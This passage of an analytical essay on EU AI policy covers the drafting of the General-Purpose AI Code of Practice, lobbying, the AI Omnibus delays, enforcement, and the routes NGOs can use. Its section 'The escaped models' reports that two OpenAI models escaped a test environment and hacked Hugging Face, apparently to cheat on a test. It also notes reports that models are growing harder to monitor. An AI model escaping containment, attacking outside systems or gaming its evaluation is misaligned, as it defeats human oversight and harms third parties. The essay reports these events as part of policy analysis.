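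The criticism fits loss of control better than cyber attacks or manipulation, which were hardly remote even in 2024. Remoteness is also a poor reason to leave a risk out, because a company should test whether its model can help build a weapon before someone uses it to build one. The two organisations' stronger argument was that well-documented harms deserved at least equal treatment, which didn't require showing that the other risks were unimportant.

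The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* seemed to move in their direction. It kept discrimination as one of five compulsory risks, after merging automated AI research into loss of human oversight. Its examples included models that pass illegal patterns of discrimination on to many products, as could happen if several banks built their loan systems on the same biased model. Companies also had to consider further risks, including privacy violations and sexual abuse material.

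Then, in the third draft, Oliver and colleagues took discrimination off the compulsory list.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
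| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Companies must consider it |
| Privacy violations | Optional | Companies must consider them | Optional | Companies must consider them |
| Child sexual abuse material | Undecided | Companies must consider it | Optional | Companies must consider it |

Critics called assessment of the other risks "optional", which slightly overstates the change. Under the third draft, a company still had to assess any other risk that it could reasonably foresee its model posing and that was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. But the company itself judged whether a risk met both conditions, and it had to consult the list of other risks only "as appropriate". In their notes, the drafters also described these as risks that companies "may choose to assess".

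The compulsory list mattered because companies had to define levels of danger in advance for each of the four risks on it, including at least one level they would not accept. The drafters' example for cyber attacks was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. A similar rule for discrimination would have forced companies to say how much bias was too much. The third draft made such levels optional for risks off the list.

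The drafters also narrowed the definition of manipulation. In the first draft, it covered large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. By the third, it meant changing people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale, for example through fraud. The drafters moved false content to the list of other risks. This helps explain why Reporters Without Borders, which left the drafting three weeks later, saw nothing in the text to protect reliable information.

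Companies had been pressing for a lighter Code. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft also brought the compulsory list closer to existing practice at Meta and Google, which left discrimination out of their own safety policies. The companies therefore probably welcomed the change, but this does not show that they caused it.

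### The chairs' reasons and the replies

The chairs and vice-chairs gave three reasons for the shorter list. They wanted to make compliance easy, they thought other laws dealt better with harms that arise in products, and they read the Act as covering only risks linked to a model's most advanced capabilities. The joint letter of late March 2025, which CDT published, answered all three. CDT had already set out the rights groups' case at greater length on 18 March in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

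#### Ease of compliance

In an explainer quoted in the letter, the chairs wrote that they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by building on a kind of safety policy that many companies already used. The explainer cited policies from nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories replied that all but one of these policies failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

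It is sensible for a voluntary code to build on existing practice, because companies can start from procedures their staff already know. That is a good reason to copy the method in those policies, which is to define dangerous levels, test for them and act when a model reaches one. The case for copying the list of dangers is much weaker, because the companies chose it themselves before the Act's rules for models applied. A code that adopts their list lets them set part of the standard by which the AI Office will judge them.

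The chairs' argument reflected a practical difficulty. Researchers had developed tests for weapons and hacking risks that gave fairly clear results, but discrimination takes many forms and is harder to test for. The signatories noted that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had nonetheless published a list of hazards for general-purpose models. The list shows that identifying such hazards is practical, but not that anyone has agreed on an acceptable level for each.

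#### Harms that arise in products

The chairs accepted that the risks they had removed were serious, but thought other laws addressed them better. They named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Whether a model discriminates against loan applicants depends partly on how the bank uses it, which data the bank supplies and where it sets the approval threshold, none of which the developer sees.

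CDT went through these laws one by one and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's strict rules cover only high-risk systems. Even there, only public bodies and some private companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and a system's provider has to manage only the risks that it can reduce through its own design or by supplying technical information.
- How the General Data Protection Regulation applies to AI models was still under discussion, and regulators would decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.
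- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The bank faces the first gap, because redesigning its loan system may not remove a bias that comes from the model. The developer must document how it looked for bias in the training data, but under the third draft it did not have to share that information with the bank. A company that builds a companion chatbot may have no duty to look for discrimination, because its product is not high-risk.

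The chairs' argument is more convincing for discrimination in lending than for sexual abuse material. Lending discrimination arises in both the model and the product, so it makes sense to divide the work between developer and bank, provided each does its share. But whether a model can generate sexual abuse material depends largely on its training data and the safeguards its developer built in, and thousands of downstream firms cannot each fix those. The signatories argued generally that risks to rights depend on how a developer trains and adjusts a model, but their case would have been stronger if they had separated the two kinds of harm.

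#### The link to high-impact capabilities

The chairs based their legal argument on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. If a small, old model discriminates just as much as a new one, the risk is arguably not specific to the new model's capabilities. Helping a novice make a biological weapon fits the definition more clearly, because weaker models cannot do it.

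The signatories replied that the definition also covers fundamental rights, and that the Act lets the Commission place a model in the strict class because of its impact as well as its capabilities. CDT added that scale makes an old harm worse, because many products depend on the same few models. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds for today's models, some discrimination grows with capability and would meet even the chairs' test.

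On the wording alone, the chairs had the stronger argument. The definition says that a systemic risk may damage fundamental rights, but it also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the critics' reading gives that requirement little effect. The critics' best evidence was a recital that gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. These examples are, in effect, broader than the legislators' definition, but a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot replace it.

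However, the chairs did not apply their own test very strictly. They kept manipulation on the compulsory list, even though a chatbot much less capable than frontier models can manipulate a lonely user. They could justify this because advanced models may manipulate far more people, and more skilfully. CDT was making much the same argument about discrimination.

The signatories also pointed to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by independent experts that described biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual abuse material as established harms. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, had also chaired that report, so it was awkward for the drafters to dismiss. But the report covers the risks of general-purpose AI as a whole, so it shows that the harms are real without showing that they meet the definition in EU law. CDT was also wrong to claim that the third draft left out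 environmental risks altogether, because they were on the list of other risks.

### Who signed the March letter

Sixteen organisations and individuals signed. The core signatories were the rights groups ARTICLE 19, CDT's European branch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. The campaign network Avaaz, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council and several academics and lawyers also signed. The Future Society and Pour Demain were the two safety organisations.

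Those two organisations had little need to sign to protect their own priorities. Every draft had required companies to assess the risks of weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and no published draft suggests that this requirement might be removed. If either organisation had thought that remote and present dangers were competing for places on the list, it could have stayed silent and let discrimination be dropped.

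The March letter's wording made it easier for safety organisations to join. In December, CDT had called the drafters' priorities backwards, which implied that the safety organisations' concerns should move down the list. The March letter mentioned loss of control as one of the included risks without objecting to it. Its signatories asked the drafters to add rights without removing other risks, so a safety organisation could support the request without compromising its own aims.

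The two organisations also had their own interests in the letter. Major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure had been on the secondary list since the second draft, and the third draft weakened the duty to consider anything on that list. Tech Policy Press's *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, an opinion piece opposing the change, called the list "shockingly broad". Safety organisations had wanted external assessment since 2023, and the letter complained that outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had chosen to identify. A company that identified fewer risks would therefore face a narrower assessment.

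The letter is modest evidence of cooperation, because signing takes little effort and BEUC, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and the Future of Life Institute did not sign. Neither did KIRA, probably because Daniel Privitera, who had spoken for it in 2023, was one of the vice-chairs who wrote the text. The Commission had appointed him as an independent expert, not as KIRA's representative. Still, he had argued in 2023 for strict rules aimed at the strongest models and was now helping to write them, while no rights organisation prominent in that year's dispute had a comparable role in the safety chapter.

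Hugging Face continued to object separately. In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, it worried that the drafters had defined risks outside any established scientific consensus, and described the general transparency commitments as "severely diminished". It welcomed lighter paperwork for open-source models without systemic risk, a change it had an interest in because its business depends on open models. But its complaint about remote risks had put it closer to the rights groups than to the largest developers.

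### The negotiators' letter

In the same week, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Their letter became public on 25 March. The signatories included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss for Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the governments as part of Spain's presidency. Those from Parliament came from four political groups, from the centre-right to the Greens. Dragoș Tudorache, who had led Parliament's team with Benifei, did not sign.

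They wrote that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused two steps in the law. Capabilities help determine which models belong in the strict class. Once a model is in that class, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, whether or not the risk comes from an advanced capability. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not reflect this.

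Their distinction is useful and would make a coherent law, but it does not quite match the law they adopted, which refers to high-impact capabilities in the definition of the risk as well as in the rules for classifying models. A court would start from that text rather than from what some of its authors later said they had meant. But the Code was not yet before a court, and Virkkunen had to decide whether to approve it while eight negotiators from both institutions were telling her that it departed from their agreement.

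### External assessment

The Code restored the outside checks that the Act had left out. In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues asked companies to obtain external risk assessments before releasing a model, unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. Assessors had to be financially independent of the company and could not answer to its management. CDT, which disliked most of the draft, called these assessments a welcome layer of scrutiny.

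The final rule, in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company to have qualified outside evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff. The company must give them enough time, with at least 20 working days suggested for most tests, and adequate access. This may include access to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that safeguards do not hide what the model can do. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without their permission, since it could otherwise train the model to pass.

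One of the two exceptions applies when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The search must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. This exception is reasonable as long as few organisations can do such work, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

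The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. Suppose that a company releases a cheaper version of its main model. It can skip the outside tests for biological weapons if:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to contribute to such an attack;
- the new model scores no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin;
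- it knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The company must make this comparison separately for each risk. If the cheaper model were better at hacking than the old one, it would still need outside testing for cyber attacks. A new flagship model will usually beat its predecessor on benchmarks, so the exception should matter most for minor releases.

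The final definition of similar models has one weakness. An older model that came out before the Code can serve as the reference if the company understands it well and has no reason to think it unsafe, even if outside evaluators have never examined it. In March, the chairs had let companies reuse earlier risk analysis only for models derived directly from a safe one, and warned that a broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". The final definition does not require the new model to derive from the old one, and even permits comparison with another company's model if enough is known about it.

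The final text also gives external evaluators a narrower role. The third draft would have had them assess systemic risks, which could include judging whether the company's reasoning was sound. Under the final rule, they test the model and the company decides whether the results are acceptable. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted an accredited body that could stop a release by withholding a certificate, but nobody has that power under the Code.

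### The last changes before publication

By late June, the drafters had partly reversed the change that the March letters attacked. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 24 June that companies had received a new version of the safety chapter, which widened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. The new version kept outside evaluators and set conditions for using internal teams.

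The next day, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and others wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging her to resist pressure to weaken the Code. Their names could attract attention that a coalition of NGOs could not. But their letter did not bring back fundamental rights or save external testing, because both were already in the version that companies had. At most, it made them harder to remove in the last two weeks. Their removal was a real possibility, since the drafters cut the duty to publish information on risk management at about this time.

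The March letters are a more plausible cause of the change on rights. They came at the right time, addressed this point and had the negotiators' authority. The drafters may also have decided on their own that the third draft was open to legal challenge, and no published record explains their decision.

The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a company to first list the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company has to draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment and sexual abuse material. It then analyses each risk and keeps those that are systemic. It must fully assess the four specified risks without this selection step.

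The developer of the model behind the bank's loan system can no longer ignore discrimination. It has to list discrimination as a possible risk and ask whether that risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread through the many products built on the model. The last two conditions are easy to meet for a model that many banks use, but the first may not be. If older models show the same bias, the developer could conclude that the risk is not systemic and assess it no further. It has to report on its processes to the AI Office, which could challenge that conclusion.

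The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the final version "tries to split the difference". That is a fair description of the procedure, but the chairs kept their position on the underlying legal question, because a link to high-impact capabilities is still required for every risk outside the four.

### What each group gained and lost

Safety organisations gained the most. The Code turned a few general sentences in the Act into duties to set limits in advance, test for dangerous capabilities and bring in outsiders. Loss of control, which many people had treated as science fiction in 2023, became a risk that companies had to assess before releasing a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the Code, predicted that it would move leading companies towards safer practices. The safety organisations' main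 losses were that the Code included no power to stop a release and allowed exceptions to outside testing.

Rights groups got less on discrimination than the second draft had offered, but on sexual abuse material and privacy they regained roughly what they had lost in March. The compulsory list still partly covers discrimination, since its definition of harmful manipulation mentions the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics such as race or religion. How much these gains matter depends on the AI Office. If it accepts brief explanations of why discrimination is not systemic, companies' duty to consider it will produce little beyond paperwork.

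Consumer groups had an indirect success. Manipulation, which BEUC and the Norwegian Consumer Council had put near the centre of their case in 2023, is one of the four compulsory risks. But the Code defines it as influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that exploits one lonely user fits that definition poorly unless it does the same to very many people. The examples that companies must consider now include public mental health, which is closer to that case. The safety chapter does not help injured consumers claim compensation, and it does not apply to models below the Act's strict class. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs gave OpenAI's o3 and one of Anthropic's Claude 4 models as examples of what it covered, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page.

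The lobbying watchdogs had no preferred list of risks. Their investigation, published at the end of April between the third draft and the partial reversal, gave critics a documented account of the companies' access. It may have made further concessions to industry more embarrassing, but its influence on the final list cannot be separated from that of the March letters.

Companies got discrimination removed from the list of risks they must assess and won a way to avoid repeating outside tests for similar models, but they did not get rid of outside testing. Microsoft, which had opposed the references to independent experts in 2023, signed a Code that requires independent evaluators. Nemitz and Oueslati saw a familiar pattern in such reversals. They recalled that Google once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from search results, and now deals with hundreds of thousands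 a year.

### Who has signed the Code

The Code had 24 signatories by March 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so most of the companies that fought over foundation models in 2023 have accepted it. Meta refused to sign. As of January 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

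Companies can sign only part of the Code because it has three separate chapters. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, the transparency and copyright chapters are open to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety chapter concerns only the few with the most advanced models. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on documentation and copyright. Meta has to do so for all the requirements the Code covers, including the assessment of systemic risks if it offers models in the strict class.

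The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much protection the Code gives. Many small providers can sign without changing much, because the safety chapter does not apply to them. For large providers, the Code is the default and straightforward way to show compliance, according to *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. Refusing to sign may give a company more freedom over how it assesses risk, but it also invites more questions.

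### The inquiry into energy reporting

The dispute over energy use was smaller but has lasted longer. The Act requires developers to document their models' energy consumption. In the Code's first draft, the European Commission also asked for details of how companies measured it, such as the hardware supplier, location, energy sources and estimated emissions. The final Code contains an exemption from energy reporting.

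Energy reporting is part of the MEP's complaint to the European Ombudsman, whose inquiry was still open in 2026. The Ombudsman can find maladministration and recommend a correction, but she cannot rewrite the Code or order anyone to publish a figure.

Like the dispute over discrimination, the complaint raises the question of whether a voluntary code can require less than the law behind it. The Code partly answers this, since Samwald and colleagues state that following its safety chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If the same is true of energy reporting, a company that uses the exemption could follow the Code and still break the law.

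## Have the rules survived, and can NGOs now use them?

The rules for general-purpose models have survived, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The campaign to delay the AI Act succeeded mainly with the rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, which now start in December 2027 or later. NGOs can complain to the AI Office about ChatGPT and some other AI systems, but they have no formal right to complain that a developer has neglected its duties for the underlying model. To get a model investigated, they must work through a company that uses it, an insider, a national authority or a scientific adviser, or persuade the AI Office to act on its own initiative.

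### The letter against delay

In June 2025 Poland, which then held the Council presidency, suggested "stopping the clock" on the AI Act. Parts of industry wanted the same, because the technical standards for complying with the Act were not ready. On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals replied in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), urging Henna Virkkunen and two other commissioners to enforce the Act instead of delaying or rewriting it.

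The case for a pause had some merit for high-risk uses. The Act requires a bank's loan-scoring system to be accurate enough, and the bank needed standards to know how to measure that. The signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards, citing an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory into how they were drafted. But companies can influence a standard without delaying it, and the bank would have lacked guidance whoever caused the delay. The case was weaker for foundation models, because the Code of Practice came out the day after the letter and set out how developers could comply.

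The signatories also feared that even "targeted changes" would lead to larger ones. They pointed to the Commission's first "omnibus", a package amending several laws at once, which in their view had badly weakened the EU's rules on corporate sustainability. Reopening a law does let negotiators change other parts of it. In the AI Act's case, the final text added a ban on "nudification" apps, a change many of the signatories could welcome.

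BEUC, Corporate Europe Observatory, EDRi and The Future Society all signed the July letter. No known letter from late 2023 had been signed by consumer groups, watchdogs and safety organisations together, and neither BEUC nor Corporate Europe Observatory had signed the March 2025 letter on the Code. But The Future Society was the only prominent safety organisation to sign in July. The Future of Life Institute, Pour Demain and Control AI did not, and neither did the watchdog LobbyControl.

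The letter was easy for such different groups to agree on because anyone who wanted the Act to work could oppose a delay without taking a position on tiers or on which risks developers should assess. It dealt mostly with fundamental rights and consumer protection and did not mention weapons or loss of control, so The Future Society signed a text that largely reflected other groups' concerns.

The groups' letters in 2026 were narrower. On 15 July, BEUC joined organisations representing consumers, digital rights, doctors, pharmacists and hospitals in asking lawmakers to keep medical devices within the scope of the Act. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety organisation CeSIA published an open letter on enforcing the rules for the most advanced models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk's summary lists two members of the European Parliament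 and several researchers as supporters, but no consumer or rights group. Consumer groups and safety organisations have signed letters together when the whole law seemed at risk, but they still tend to campaign separately on their own priorities.

### What the AI Omnibus postponed

In its Digital Omnibus on AI of 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the amendments the groups had feared. The high-risk rules, due to start in August 2026, would instead wait for standards and guidelines, until December 2027 at the latest, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *AI Act changes* that there had been "intense lobbying" for a delay.

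In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's digital proposals, article by article, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. They concluded that the Commission had adopted the main messages of Google, Microsoft and Meta on both AI and data protection. The comparison helps show which companies got what they had asked for, but it cannot show why, because the late standards gave the Commission its own reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

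The two watchdogs also found that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times since the 2024 elections, compared with once in the whole previous term. Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, since one far-right group had declared no meetings on AI in the earlier term. The meetings also do little to explain Parliament's vote to adopt its position on the delay. It passed by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, so most of the mainstream parties must have supported it.

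Parliament replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, so that companies would know when the rules applied even if the standards were late again. Talks with the governments then broke down, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The two sides reached a deal in May 2026. High-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028 (The EU AI Act Newsletter, 2026). The adopted law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left the start of enforcement for general-purpose models at 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

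This is close to the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023, when they favoured binding rules for uses of AI but not for models. The Commission can now fine a model's developer for withholding information from a bank, but the bank has another year before it must meet the high-risk rules for scoring loan applicants. The applicants lose most from the delay because the postponed duties apply directly to the system that scores them.

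The groups cannot claim much credit for the survival of the model rules. The Commission's proposal did not change the rules' enforcement date, so the groups had little to defend when Parliament and the governments began to negotiate. The campaign of July 2025 may have discouraged the Commission from going further. The Code probably mattered more. It gave developers a finished guide to compliance, which most of the largest had signed, so they could hardly argue that they did not know what to do.

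According to the European Commission, the new ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it takes effect in December 2026. The ban is stricter than the Code's duty to consider the risk, but it does not require developers of general-purpose models to look for the problem in advance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents from developers, request access to their models and evaluate them, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Stan reported a few days later that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. If the AI Office finds a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have the developer withdraw or recall the model.

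The Office may have independent experts evaluate models on its behalf, according to a passage in the Act's recitals reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These experts would answer to the Office, unlike the evaluators whom developers choose under the Code. But the Office decides when to use them, and developers can release a model without waiting for their evaluation.

Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Both figures probably describe the same team. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the Act's computing threshold by mid-2025, so the unit has roughly one person for each model on that outdated list. It could examine a few models closely or many on paper, but not every model in depth.

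On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. His firm represents developers in the EU and received the requests on their behalf. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects developers to have their documentation ready.

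#### The escaped models

The first hard case arose before the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test they were taking. The incident involved two of the four risks the Code requires companies to assess, cyber attacks and loss of control.

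On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation seems to have consisted mainly of questions. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

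It is unclear how far the Act applies. The New York Times pointed out that the law generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI models were being tested when they escaped. The exemption would be a weaker defence for any model that OpenAI was already selling, and Stan describes one of the two as the company's flagship. Safety organisations see the exemption as a serious gap, because a model that can escape from a test is dangerous even before its release.

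Politicians and campaigners have criticised the Commission for moving too slowly. Axel Voss, one of the Act's negotiators, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter in November, the three safety organisations asked the Commission to follow its questions with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that developers declare. Verification is a sensible priority because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a developer has used.

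### What an outside group can do

An NGO that believes a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models has several possible ways to act, but none gives it the right to have the model investigated.

| Route | Who can use it | Covers a developer's duties for its model? |
|---|---|---|
| Public complaint tool | Any person or organisation | No, only certain AI systems |
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build on the model | Yes |
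| Whistleblower tool | People who work with the developer | Yes |
| Scientific-panel alert | The panel itself | Yes |
| Collective court action | Designated consumer organisations | Possibly, if the breach harms consumers |
| European Ombudsman | People and organisations in the EU | No, only the Commission's own conduct |

#### Complaints about systems

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. These include systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its underlying model, so BEUC could use the tool to complain that the chatbot was manipulating users in a way the Act bans. BEUC could not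 use it to complain that OpenAI had failed to test the model.

This may still suit consumer groups well, because a chatbot that exploits lonely users may break the ban on harmful manipulation even if it poses no systemic risk under the Code. If a small company built the chatbot on someone else's model, BEUC or one of its members would have to complain to a national authority.

The AI Office may also investigate a model's developer at the request of a national market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. An NGO could therefore file a complaint showing that several products share a fault and ask the authority to request an investigation. The authority can refuse, however, and EUbusiness notes that enforcement depends on governments giving these authorities enough resources.

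#### Complaints from companies and insiders

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, only downstream providers have a right to complain that a developer has breached its duties for a model. A bank that builds its own loan system on a model would qualify. If the developer refused to explain the model's limitations, the bank could send the AI Office a signed form setting out why it qualifies, what the developer did wrong and what evidence it has. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* warns that the channel is not anonymous, so a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on.

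An NGO without standing could help such a company write its complaint. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance would be a natural partner. An NGO that offered its own AI system, such as an advice chatbot for consumers, might qualify as a downstream provider, though the AI Office would have to accept that reading.

The whistleblower tool is more promising for breaches that customers cannot see, such as a developer hiding a dangerous test result. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Commission launched it in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, explains in its guidance that the tool explicitly covers developers of general-purpose models. Insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure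 inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, so using the tool was riskier in its first eight months. NGOs can advise potential whistleblowers on that protection and on what to report. Outside evaluators whom developers hire under the Code may also count as contractors, which would let some independent testers report directly to the regulator.

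#### The scientific panel

The Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the strict class. An NGO can send the panel evidence but cannot make it raise an alert. Safety organisations are probably best placed to use this route, because the panel needs technical evidence about models and they produce more of it than consumer groups do. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has worked at The Future Society, although panel members must act independently.

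NGOs have a more formal voice in the Advisory Forum, whose absence was a complaint in the July 2025 letter. On 16 November 2026, the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. The other comes from a Portuguese AI company. Members are considering whether to work on AI companions, a topic close to BEUC's original concerns, or AI agents. The forum can advise the Commission but has no power over developers.

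#### Courts

The AI Act amends Directive 2020/1828, according to the Act's title as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). That directive allows designated consumer organisations to sue a company on behalf of many people when it breaks certain EU laws and harms consumers' collective interests. A lawsuit over a banned form of manipulation would fit these conditions well, but one over a missing technical document would be much harder to win. Developers owe that document to authorities and downstream companies, and the court would want to know how its absence had harmed consumers.

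Individuals seeking compensation lost one possible route in 2025, when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, to the dismay of the groups that signed the July letter. The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024 covers software, but people cannot claim under it for discrimination alone. A rejected loan applicant would still have to rely mainly on national law and on rules against discrimination.

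An NGO also could not easily take the Commission to court for failing to investigate a developer. The EU's courts generally hear a private challenge only if the decision concerns the challenger directly and individually, which is rarely true of an NGO campaigning for the public.

#### The Digital Services Act

On ChatGPT, NGOs may get further with the Digital Services Act than with the AI Act. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law, so OpenAI must assess the risks the service poses to fundamental rights, elections and minors. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers the law the main framework for such risks. This partly supports the Code's chairs, who argued in 2025 that other laws dealt better with harms arising in products. But these duties do not cover smaller chatbots, and the law does not govern how developers train their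 models.

#### Complaints so far

It is hard to tell how much groups have used the new routes, because the AI Office treats the information it receives as confidential. An NGO's complaint would become public only if the NGO announced it or the Office acted on it. The watchdogs' public complaints have mostly concerned the Commission's conduct rather than developers' models.

In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), submitted in November, the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger safeguards for third parties, such as NGOs, who give the Commission information. The draft rules cover proceedings about AI systems, the same cases in which NGOs can complain directly.

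### The inquiry into the AI envoy

In June 2026, the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI. That month, Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby wrote to the Commission about his possible conflicts of interest. He chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large interests in AI. He also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power generation for data centres, and of the investment fund Temasek, which holds stakes across the digital industry.

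The Commission had not replied when the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The Ombudsman asked the Commission to answer the groups. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory alleged that Snabe also owned shares worth millions of euros in AI companies, and that the appointment broke the Commission's ethics rules. Opening an inquiry does not settle whether it did.

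Snabe's board positions are documented, and he has an obvious conflict of interest to manage because he advises on industrial AI while chairing Siemens, one of Europe's largest industrial companies. But his appointment has little direct connection with the rules for general-purpose models. His task is to promote the use of AI in industry, and the AI Office enforces the model rules. Siemens makes industrial equipment, so it has more at stake in how the Act treats machinery than in the model rules, and the negotiators had settled the machinery part of the Omnibus before he took up the post.

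Snabe continued to work despite the inquiry. On 18 November, he outlined his plans for industrial AI to the AI Board, where the member states' representatives discuss how to apply the Act.
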